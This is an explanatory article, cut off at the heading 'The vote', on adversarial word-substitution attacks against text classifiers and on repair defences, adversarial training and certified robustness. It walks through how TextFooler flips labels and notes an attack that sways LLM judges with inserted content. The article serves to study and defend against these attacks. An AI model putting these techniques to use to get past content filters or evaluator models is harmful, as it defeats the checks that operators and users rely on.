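# Repairing adversarial texts for neural text classifiers, compared with adversarial training and certified robustness

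## How changing a few words flips a classifier's label, and how defences are scored

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, websites to flag abuse, and companies to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most are now neural networks, and swapping a few words for near-synonyms can often change the label they give, even though a human reader would still give the old one. The altered text is an *adversarial text*. The automatic search that produces it is a *word-substitution attack*, and the network it targets is the *victim classifier*.

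There are three kinds of defence. *Repair* changes the wording of an incoming text, or the network's internal representation of it, to restore the correct label. *Adversarial training* changes the network's weights beforehand by training it on attacked or worst-case inputs. *Certified* methods prove that no change from a stated set can alter the label. Their published scores are hard to compare because the tests differ in what they count and what they allow the attacker to do.

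### From words to label probabilities

A neural classifier does arithmetic, so its first job is to turn words into numbers. It looks up each word, or fragment of a word, in a table of vectors. A vector here is a list of a few hundred numbers, and words with similar uses tend to have similar lists. The layers above combine these vectors. Older designs slide a small window along the text (convolutional networks) or process it word by word (recurrent networks such as the LSTM). BERT, the victim classifier in much of this literature, relates every position in the text to every other through twelve layers and about 110 million parameters, which was a lot in 2019 and is tiny now. The last layer gives one score *z* per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

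*p*(label *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The label with the highest probability is the output.

Two tasks recur in this research. In sentiment labelling, the network decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The IMDB collection has long reviews of about 215 words, and the MR collection has single sentences of about 20 words. In news-topic labelling, the network assigns a short item from the AG News collection to World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on these tasks, and it correctly labelled 90.9% of their IMDB sample and 94.2% of their AG News sample.

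An attacker does not need to see the classifier's internals. Commercial services often return probabilities along with the label. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) shows one whose sentiment interface gave separate confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". These values help the attacker because a change that fails to flip the label may still lower the correct label's probability, and the attacker can build on that change.

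### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that later work most often uses as a benchmark, was built by Jin and colleagues on this feedback. For example, the sentence "The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly" has the true label "positive". The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Text sent to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.97 |
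| Without "excellent" | 0.71 |
| Without "friendly" | 0.83 |
| Without "soup" | 0.95 |
| Without "staff" | 0.96 |
| "excellent" becomes "superb" | 0.96 |
| "excellent" becomes "fine" | 0.81 |
| "excellent" becomes "admirable" | 0.66 |
| "admirable" stays; "friendly" becomes "cordial" | 0.58 |
| "admirable" stays; "friendly" becomes "amiable" | 0.47 |
| "admirable" stays; "friendly" becomes "amicable" | 0.41 |

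The attack first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the true label's probability falls. Deleting "excellent" lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.71, so the word scores 0.26. "Friendly" scores 0.14, while "soup" and "staff" score close to zero. If deleting a word flips the label, its score also includes the rise in the wrong label's probability. The attack removes stop words such as "the" and "was" from the ranking because replacing them would break the grammar.

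Then it takes the top word, "excellent", and lists up to K near-synonyms, where K is the *candidate list size*, the number of replacement words the attack may try at each position. TextFooler sets K to 50. The candidates are the nearest words in a table of vectors tuned for synonymy, and each must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word. The attack removes candidates with a different part of speech, such as the noun "excellence". It also puts each candidate into the sentence, turns the old and new sentences into vectors with a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart. In a film review containing the phrase "melrose place", the attack changed "place" to "spot" with this check and to "mise" without it.

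Suppose "superb", "fine" and "admirable" remain as candidates. None flips the label, so the attack keeps "admirable", which lowers the probability of "positive" the most, and moves on to "friendly". Here two candidates, "amiable" and "amicable", bring that probability below one half and flip the label. TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, which might be "amiable", even if "amicable" lowers the probability further. The classifier then labels "The soup was admirable and the staff were amiable" negative. The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders "admirable". The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label flips.

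This toy run takes 16 queries, counting the deletions of stop words that the table leaves out. The real attack averaged 357 queries against BERT on AG News. It cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News by changing 22% of the words, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB by changing only about 6%. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still labelled 80.8% of the AG News texts correctly.

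Whether the altered texts keep their meaning is less settled. Human judges in the same study gave original and altered film-review sentences the same label 92% of the time. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) reports less favourable results on three datasets, where judges identified the right sentiment in 90% to 96% of the originals but only 79% to 83% of TextFooler's versions. So perhaps one in ten of the texts that researchers count as adversarial has changed sentiment for human readers too, and a defence that does not recover the original label on those texts should arguably not be marked wrong.

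### Other attacks, and the size of the candidate list

Most rival attacks keep the loop of ranking, substituting and querying but change part of it. TextBugger ranks sentences before words. For each chosen word, it tries four character-level edits (inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters or using a look-alike character) and replacement with one of only five neighbouring words. PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from the hand-built dictionary WordNet and can also swap names of people and places. It orders replacements by multiplying each word's importance by how much its best substitute harms the classifier's prediction. In one of the paper's examples, changing "nuclear" to "atomic" in a news item about South Korea changed the label from Science/Technology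 to World.

TextFooler's word list ignores context, so it could include "broke" as a substitute for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". BAE instead blanks out a word, or inserts a blank beside it, and uses BERT to fill the gap. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word visible while BERT generates alternatives, so that they stay closer to its meaning. It also ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. Back-translation attacks rephrase the whole sentence instead of substituting individual words. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) translates the sentence into other languages and back, then tries the resulting paraphrases until one changes the prediction.

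In all attacks that work from a list of substitutes, a larger K gives the attacker more words to try but also admits some that are not really synonyms. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, varied K while holding the other settings fixed. The share of correct labels fell as K rose, then nearly levelled off at about K = 50. They adopted 50 as a standard and also set a minimum sentence similarity, a ceiling on the share of words changed (30% for AG News, 10% for IMDB), and a budget of K queries per word of text. An average AG News item of 44 words therefore allows 2,200 queries.

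Such settings make scores from different papers hard to compare, even for undefended models. Under these limits, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 19.1% on AG News, compared with 12.5% in the original paper. On IMDB the accuracy was lower than in the original paper, 10.3% compared with 13.6%, so the limits cannot fully explain the differences. Separately trained copies of BERT and different samples of texts presumably matter too. A defended score is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended score from the same experiment.

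### Changing the input, the weights or the guarantee

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) express the choice between adversarial training and repair in terms of the classifier's weights, θ, and an adversarial text, x̂. Adversarial training looks for new weights under which x̂ gets its correct label, by minimising the classifier's error on the worst inputs an attacker could find. Repair keeps θ and looks for a function T such that the old classifier labels T(x̂) correctly.

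Adversarial training needs access to the classifier's weights, but it doesn't slow the classifier down once training is over. Repair adds computation for each text it processes, but some forms work even when the defender can reach the classifier only through an interface. Some repair systems first run a *detector*, which decides whether a text is adversarial and so needs repair. Others use *purification*, which treats inputs without first identifying the words an attacker has altered. Instead of repairing the texts its detector flags, a system could reject them, but Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* that false alarms would then shut out honest users, and that an attacker could exploit the rejections to deny service.

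Unlike the other two approaches, a certified method gives a mathematical bound on what any allowed change can do, though it may also retrain the classifier or randomise its input. Li and colleagues therefore divide defences into empirical and certified. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) uses three classes closer to the ones here, with repair falling mostly under "perturbation control".

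### One batch of texts, several scores

Most of the evidence comes from four measures, and an invented batch of 1,000 film reviews can show how they differ. Suppose the victim classifier labels 920 of the unattacked reviews correctly. Its *clean accuracy* is 92%. TextFooler then attacks those 920 and flips the labels of 870, leaving 50 correct. The *after-attack accuracy*, the share of all texts still labelled correctly after the attack, is therefore 5%.

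Someone then builds a repair system and runs it on a saved file of the 870 successful adversarial texts. The classifier labels 696 of the repaired texts correctly, so the *repair rate* is 696 out of 870, or 80%.

Next, the same person installs the repair system permanently in front of the classifier and restarts TextFooler from the original reviews. Every query now passes through the repair step, so TextFooler must find a wording that still gets the wrong label after repair, not just one that fools the bare classifier. Suppose it succeeds on 680 of the 920. That leaves 240 correct labels, an after-attack accuracy of 24%.

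The two scores describe the same system on the same reviews. Their different denominators account for only a small part of the difference. If the repair step does no harm to the 50 reviews that withstood the first attack, then 50 + 696 = 746 of the 1,000 reviews (74.6%) get the right label in the file-based test. The remaining drop, from 74.6% to 24%, comes entirely from letting the attacker search against the repaired system.

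*Certified accuracy* is the share of reviews for which a method can prove, without running an attack, that the label is correct and stays correct under every allowed change. Suppose each replaceable word can be swapped for any of 50 candidates, in any combination. A review with just ten replaceable words then has 51¹⁰ versions, more than 10¹⁷, which is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them together. If a method can prove this for 150 of the 1,000 reviews, certified accuracy is 15%. Where the proof is exact, no attack limited to those swaps can bring after-attack accuracy below 15%, but some methods offer the guarantee only at a stated statistical confidence. Of the 240 reviews that TextFooler failed to break, the other 90 have no such proof.

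| Measure | Out of | Correct labels in the invented batch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | all 1,000 reviews | 920 (92%) |
| After-attack accuracy, no defence | all 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Repair rate on the saved file | 870 successful adversarial texts | 696 (80%) |
| After-attack accuracy, repair installed | all 1,000 | 240 (24%) |
| Certified accuracy | all 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

The 80% and the 24% are based on published figures. Dong and colleagues report repairing about 80% of adversarial texts. Gupta and colleagues report that their rewriter raised BERT's "adversarial accuracy" under the TextFooler attack from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences. They define adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack's success rate. If that rate counts only texts the classifier originally labelled correctly, as the rate in Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark seems to, judging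 from the benchmark's numbers, then 24.0% corresponds to roughly 22% of all texts.

Many papers also report the average number of queries per attack, a rough measure of the attacker's effort. *GenFighter*, a defence from 2024, still used the same set of scores as the 2021 benchmark, and likewise measured all of them except clean accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. With a sample that size, a score near 24% has a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points either way, so small differences between defences may be noise.

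### What the attacker is up against

The file-based exercise above is a *fixed-set test*, which uses adversarial texts made in advance by attacking the undefended classifier. The second exercise is a *live-attack test*, in which the attack queries the defended system while searching for adversarial texts. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "static" and "targeted".

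Even without a defence, a classifier can be far more accurate on adversarial texts made to fool another model than on those made to fool it. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network and gave them to an ordinary BERT, which labelled 90.2% correctly, almost matching its accuracy on unaltered reviews. When TextFooler attacked BERT itself, BERT's accuracy was 13.6%. Adversarial texts are tailored to the model under attack, so any change to that model, including adding a repair step, can make them less effective.

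Even when TextFooler is run live against a repaired classifier, using its output probabilities, nothing in the unmodified attack's design accounts for the repair. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image classifiers, defines an *adaptive attack* as one constructed after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the agreed rules on what an attacker may see and change. For instance, if a repair system worked by turning rare words back into common ones, an adaptive attacker might remove the rare words from the candidate list and search among the common ones.

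Researchers in this field use "aware" loosely. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) reports results for every combination of three classifiers, three datasets and four attacks twice, once with an attacker unaware of the defence and once with an aware one. The aware attacker runs a standard attack through the defence, so this is a live-attack test but not necessarily an adaptive one.

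*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends evaluating a defence mostly with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and using attacks that ignore it as a sanity check. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), from a neighbouring field, gives some idea of why. It tests defences against attacks that try to infer what data was used to build a language model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. One defence limited a standard attack to a score of 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but an attacker who knew about the defence and changed the attack's statistic reached 0.694.

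## Why small word changes work on neural classifiers

Researchers give several overlapping explanations for why word-substitution attacks succeed. The search may be good at finding texts just across the classifier's decision boundary, where one label's probability overtakes another's. The substitutes may be words that were rare in the training data. Or the classifier may rely on patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Critics add that many attacked texts have changed in meaning, so the scores may overstate how often the classifier is wrong.

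### Stopping just past the boundary

TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so it should leave most texts only slightly past the classifier's decision boundary. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists ten randomly chosen attacks on a BERT trained on MR film-review sentences. Nine succeeded. In seven of those, BERT gave the wrong label a probability between 50% and 66%, although it had given its original label at least 99% in six of the seven cases. In the other two, the wrong label's probability was 87% and 99.8%. Ten attacks are a small sample, but the pattern is what a greedy search should produce.

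Several small changes can together erase such certainty. With two labels, a probability of 99% means that the scores fed into the softmax differ by about 4.6. Nine swaps that each reduce this difference by 0.52 are enough to flip the label. Some ordinary edits would raise the difference and others would lower it, but the attack keeps only the swaps that lower it.

How far a swap can move a score depends on how steep the network is around the text. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, put this as a bound. If the swaps move the input vector *x* by δ, a score *F* can change by at most

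|*F*(*x* + δ) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ *T*ⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

*M*ⱼ bounds the slope of the score along coordinate *j*, and *T*ⱼₖ bounds how quickly that slope changes. Near-synonyms have similar vectors, so each δⱼ is small, but each word has hundreds of coordinates and the terms add up. Training that kept both bounds low made LSTM and convolutional classifiers harder to fool, which fits this explanation.

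If attacked texts sit close to the boundary, that would also help explain why changing a few words at random often restores the correct label. The geometry doesn't explain why the boundary runs so close to ordinary sentences.

### Rarer substitutes

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that attacks remove with the words they insert. They counted how often each word occurs in the classifier's training set and took the natural logarithm, so a drop of 2.3 means the inserted word is ten times rarer. Their main target was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that was trained for longer. They attacked it with PWWS and with the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which evolves a population of altered texts over many rounds. They also ran two simple baseline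 attacks, one of which swaps random words for random WordNet synonyms.

The substitutes were rarer than the words they replaced in every comparison. On IMDB, the words PWWS replaced had a mean log frequency of 6.9, and their substitutes had a mean of 4.4, or roughly 1,000 occurrences against 80. Some substitutes never occur in the training set. Without those, the gap on IMDB stays large (6.9 against 5.0), but on SST-2 it shrinks because the substitutes' mean rises from 2.9 to 4.0, against 4.8 for the original words.

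The same study turns this regularity into a detector and a repair method, FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions). FGWS picks out every word in the incoming text whose training-set frequency falls below a threshold. For each one it gathers the WordNet synonyms and the six or eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, and puts in the most frequent candidate if that is more common than the word itself. The classifier then labels the rewritten text *X′*. FGWS declares the input *X* adversarial if the probability of the label *y* that the classifier first gave has dropped by more than a second threshold, γ:

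*f*(*X*)ᵧ − *f*(*X′*)ᵧ > γ

(The subscript stands for the label *y*.) Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unattacked validation texts.

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a line praising a romantic comedy. RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive, with 99.9% probability, to negative, with 56.3%. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and the probability of "positive" returned to 99.9%.

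| Attack on RoBERTa | Log frequency, words taken out | Log frequency, words put in | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after FGWS | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.5% |
| IMDB, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| SST-2, random synonyms | 5.4 | 2.1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 61.3% |
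| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% |

RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2. FGWS therefore recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to PWWS on IMDB, but under 40% of the accuracy lost to the genetic attack on SST-2. Its false-alarm rates on the test sets were 9.3% and 11.4%. Rewriting unattacked texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. FGWS restored more accuracy than DISP against all four attacks on both datasets. DISP is an earlier system that uses one BERT network to detect altered words and another to recover the originals. All these figures come from fixed-set tests.

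The random-synonym rows cast doubt on the idea that rarity flips the label. Random swaps introduced even rarer words than PWWS did, yet RoBERTa still labelled about 87% of the texts correctly. Attacks target words that matter to the prediction. Many of those words are common, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is, so some of the frequency gap would probably appear however the synonyms were chosen.

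Attacks also don't need rare words to succeed. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted words in the same way for four attacks on BERT. On AG News, TextFooler replaced words that occurred a median of 736 times in the training set with words that occurred a median of 18 times. BERT-ATTACK's medians were 585 and 344, a much smaller drop, yet it flipped BERT's prediction on 79% of the texts it tried, compared with 85% for TextFooler. FGWS would presumably be less effective against BERT-ATTACK, which Mozes and colleagues did not test.

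Unfamiliarity does seem to explain part of the attacks' success. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts with near-synonyms swapped in, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp business reviews. Mozes and colleagues also found that limiting attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words weakened them substantially. But the limit also left fewer possible substitutes, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

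### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers are fragile because they have learned something true. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. The paper makes this precise for two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is *useful* if, for some ρ > 0,

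E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

so that on average it points towards the right label. It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ, that is, if for some γ > 0 (unrelated to the FGWS threshold),

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. It helps on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can turn it round.

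Suppose favourable reviews tend to say "film" and unfavourable ones "movie". The word then predicts the label, and swapping it reverses the prediction without changing what the review says. A similar correlation may explain an example in Morris and colleagues, where an attack flipped BERT's label for a review sentence by changing "film" to "films".

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image almost invisibly so that an ordinary classifier classified it as a different class, chosen at random, and then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, nearly the whole training set now looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, they used the same wrong class for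 every image of a given class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The networks can only have achieved this accuracy by learning from the tiny alterations, so they must carry real information about the classes.

The argument does not cover every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial images that do not exploit such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate kind called "adversarial bugs".

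The matching experiment for text would involve attacking thousands of reviews, keeping the wrong labels, and training a new classifier on them to see whether it learns real sentiment. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If separately trained classifiers learn the same fragile features, texts that fool one should also fool another. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) found moderate transfer of this kind between models on Yelp reviews. But the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues altered to fool a convolutional network rarely fooled BERT.

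Word counts give a more direct hint, because some adversarial substitutions would fool even a classifier that only counted words. For each word, Hauser and colleagues found the class that uses it most, relative to the amount of text in that class. On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed were most typical of the true class, compared with only 25% of the words it inserted, which is chance level for four classes. BERT-ATTACK's figures were 66% and 23%. On Yelp, which has two classes, BERT-ATTACK's figures were 75% and 36%, so most of its substitutes were more typical of the wrong class.

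These counts are not conclusive. A word with 18 occurrences can appear more often in one class by chance, and a network that learns this chance association has overfitted, which is a different fault from learning a true but fragile pattern. Other words appear more often in one class because of their meaning. One of the ten attacks that Morris and colleagues print replaced "powerful" with "pompous" in praise of a story, and "pompous" presumably appears more often in bad reviews because it is an insult.

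### Whether attacked texts keep their meaning

Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the class that people assign, and *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* makes a similar claim for the genetic attack. Later studies have mostly been less favourable, partly because they asked raters a different question. People tend to call two long passages "similar" if most of the words match, so Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed words and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning.

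Morris and colleagues took 100 successful adversarial texts for each combination of attack and dataset and had paid online workers rate them on a five-point scale, with ten ratings per text. They required an average rating of 4 ("agree"), which neither TextFooler nor the genetic attack reached. An automatic grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

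Hauser and colleagues had five workers rate each of 100 single-word swaps per attack, shown with a few words of context. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") on a seven-point scale, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative. Some of the reviews were unaltered, and the rest were the output of nine attacks.

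| Study | Question to raters | TextFooler | Lowest-scoring attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.70 (genetic) |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does this swap preserve the meaning? (1–7) | 3.47 | 1.85 (BAE) |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Is the review positive or negative? | 85.9% gave the original label | 55.4% (BAE and CLARE, another attack that uses a language model) |

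The most quoted result in this debate is the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. Nobody rated those texts whole. The estimate comes from the ratings of single swaps, through the formula

*P*(valid) ≈ Σᵢ *p*(*i*) · *q*ⁱ

where *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the share of swaps that raters accept. With *q* = 0.24, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance of being valid and a text with three has about 1.4%. The formula treats swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this errs on the generous side, since readers probably grow stricter as changes pile up. It could also err the other way, because if good swaps cluster in certain texts, more of those texts survive whole than the formula allows.

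The estimate may still be consistent with the findings of Dyrmishi and colleagues, because a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. Their readers gave 85.9% of the short reviews altered by TextFooler the original label, not significantly below the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is bad English but still sounds like praise. Across all nine attacks, however, readers gave the original label only 71.9% of the time. They suspected that a computer had been involved in 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones.

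Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at where bad swaps come from. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the senses, so it could turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". In an automatic check of 26,600 PWWS swaps on AG News, only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word. The true share of acceptable swaps may be higher, because WordNet is a strict standard and automatic sense-matching makes mistakes. They also found that the sentence encoder meant to filter out bad swaps barely distinguishes them from good ones, since replacing words with their opposites lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

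Hauser and colleagues found another loophole in TextFooler's similarity check. The check compares each new version of the text with the previous version, so the text can drift away from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They required a cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any new grammatical error. TextFooler's success rate dropped from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. The word-similarity limit accounted for most of the drop, since removing it alone raised the IMDB rate to 87.1%. BERT is therefore vulnerable to changes that readers accept, but several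 times less than the original success rates suggest. A more thorough search might find more attacks that succeed within these limits.

### Which label a repair should restore

Repair scores treat the dataset's original label as correct. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave BAE's texts that label only 55.4% of the time. A repair system that restored the original label to 90% of these texts would score 90%, even though it would contradict at least a third of the readers' answers. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a study in which many altered texts had either lost their original label or divided the raters.

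The romantic comedy from the FGWS example shows the difficulty. A reader could reasonably take "impertinent odoriferous" to describe a bad comedy and label the sentence "negative". FGWS's "positive" label counts as correct because FGWS recovered the sentence as it was before the attack.

Whether a repair method deserves credit for restoring the original label depends on who changed the text. If someone tampered with another person's review, the original label is the right one to recover. A spammer or an abusive poster, however, writes the altered text and wants people to read it. If the word swaps make a message no longer abusive, a filter that lets it through has arguably made no error. Dyrmishi and colleagues make this point about hate speech that readers no longer find hateful. To score repair fairly in that setting, researchers would need new human labels for the attacked texts, or at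 least an attack such as TextFooler whose output mostly keeps its original label.

### Large language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers the size of BERT or smaller. Bouri and colleagues still used LSTM and convolutional networks in 2026, though they cite recent studies in which adversarial changes also mislead large language models used as classifiers.

The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) measures a related weakness in models that judge other models' answers. The attack, ASA, evolves its text by changing individual tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and paraphrasing, and needs only the judge's responses. It succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Attacks made for one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time, and proprietary models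 were more resistant than open ones. A majority vote among seven different models reduced the 73.8% success rate to 19.3%.

Maloyan attributes these failures to the models' sensitivity to small changes in their input. But ASA adds instructions or content designed to sway the verdict, so it has far more freedom than an attack that only swaps near-synonyms in a review. The 73.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a synonym swap alone would change Gemma's answer.

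## Repair by rewording and voting: the two-network method of Dong and colleagues

If most attacked texts sit just past the decision boundary, another small change of wording has a good chance of pushing them back. Dong and colleagues built a complete repair system on this idea in 2021 and 2022. Two networks label each incoming text, and a detector compares their outputs. When the outputs look suspicious, the system rewords the text repeatedly, has both networks label the new versions, and returns a version with the label that wins the vote.

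Rewording by machine translation worked best. It restored the correct label to between two thirds and four fifths of the adversarial texts, depending on whether the count includes texts the detector missed. But the detector also flags a fifth or more of ordinary texts, which matters a lot when attacks are rare.

The idea came from the same group's work on images. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made 500 slightly altered copies of an image classifier and counted how many gave an image a different label from the original network. For ordinary images of handwritten digits, about 4% of the copies did so. For adversarial images, the figure was between 28% and 59%, depending on the attack. It was 33% for images that the network misclassified without any attack, so an unstable label is as much a sign of a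 hard case as of tampering. A changed label is not necessarily correct, and it was still unknown whether rewording a text would restore its correct label.

### Two networks and a threshold

The two networks must be trained separately on the same task. Dong and colleagues used a convolutional network called TextCNN and an LSTM, both far smaller than BERT. They trained both networks on IMDB, on the MR film-review sentences, and on News Aggregator, which contains headlines in four categories (business, science and technology, entertainment, and health).

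The simplest detector would flag a text whenever the networks disagree, but it would miss adversarial texts that fool both. To measure how often that happens, Dong and colleagues used TextBugger, limited to synonym swaps, to make 1,000 adversarial texts per dataset against each network, and tested them on the other one. Of the texts made against TextCNN, 54% also fooled the LSTM on News Aggregator, 55% on MR and 31% on IMDB. Of those made against the LSTM, 20% to 50% also fooled TextCNN, depending on the dataset.

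So the detector also looks at how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If TextCNN gives label *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the LSTM gives it *q*ᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The detector passes a text as normal only if the labels match and *D* is below a threshold ε.

In one of the paper's examples, a back-translation attack turned praise for "an appealingly juvenile trifle" into praise for "a delightful childish trifle". Both networks labelled the new sentence negative, TextCNN with a probability of 0.966 and the LSTM with 0.681. The divergence between their outputs is 0.966 × ln(0.966/0.681) + 0.034 × ln(0.034/0.319), or about 0.26. This exceeds the threshold of 0.111, so the detector flagged the sentence even though both networks had misclassified it.

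Dong and colleagues chose ε for each network and dataset by automatically searching for the value that best separated misclassified texts from correctly classified ones, in a set with equal numbers of each. The values ranged from 0.027 for News Aggregator headlines to 0.18 for IMDB reviews.

### Three ways to reword a flagged text

The defender rewords a text with synonym swaps and translation to recover its correct label. Both methods come from attacks, which use them to make a classifier mislabel text.

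| Method | How it rewords | What it did to "a delightful childish trifle" |
|---|---|---|
| RP (random perturbation) | Swaps up to four randomly chosen words for near neighbours in a table of word vectors | "a charming silly trifles" |
| SubW | Swaps up to four words, chosen for their effect on the divergence | "a delightful childlike trifling" |
| ParaPer | Translates the text into another language and back | "A delightful childish little thing" (through Hungarian) |

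SubW adapts TextBugger's search. It finds the sentence *s* with the largest divergence, then scores each word *w* in it by how much the divergence falls when the word is missing:

importance(*w*) = *D*(*s*) − *D*(*s* without *w*)

SubW replaces the highest-scoring words. It has no access to the correct label, so the replacements are meant to make the networks agree, and the vote determines the label.

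ParaPer reworded texts using an online translation service and 25 languages. If 25 rewordings were not enough, it translated through two foreign languages in a row, which produced up to 625 more. Dong and colleagues therefore capped all three methods at 650 rewordings per text.

A rewording can restore the correct label without bringing the text closer to the original. In one MR sentence, an attack changed "a silly, self-indulgent film" to "a silly, indulgent film", which ParaPer then reworded as "a silly, sumptuous movie". The networks correctly labelled the result negative, although "sumptuous" is closer to praise than either earlier word. The repaired text is therefore not a reliable guide to what the writer first wrote.

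Rewording can only help if the label depends on what a text means, which is not the case when detecting machine-written text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that paraphrasing leaves its own signature on both human and machine writing, and that a defence built on paraphrasing made detection worse. They could remove invisible characters and look-alike letters but could not reverse synonym swaps.

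### The vote

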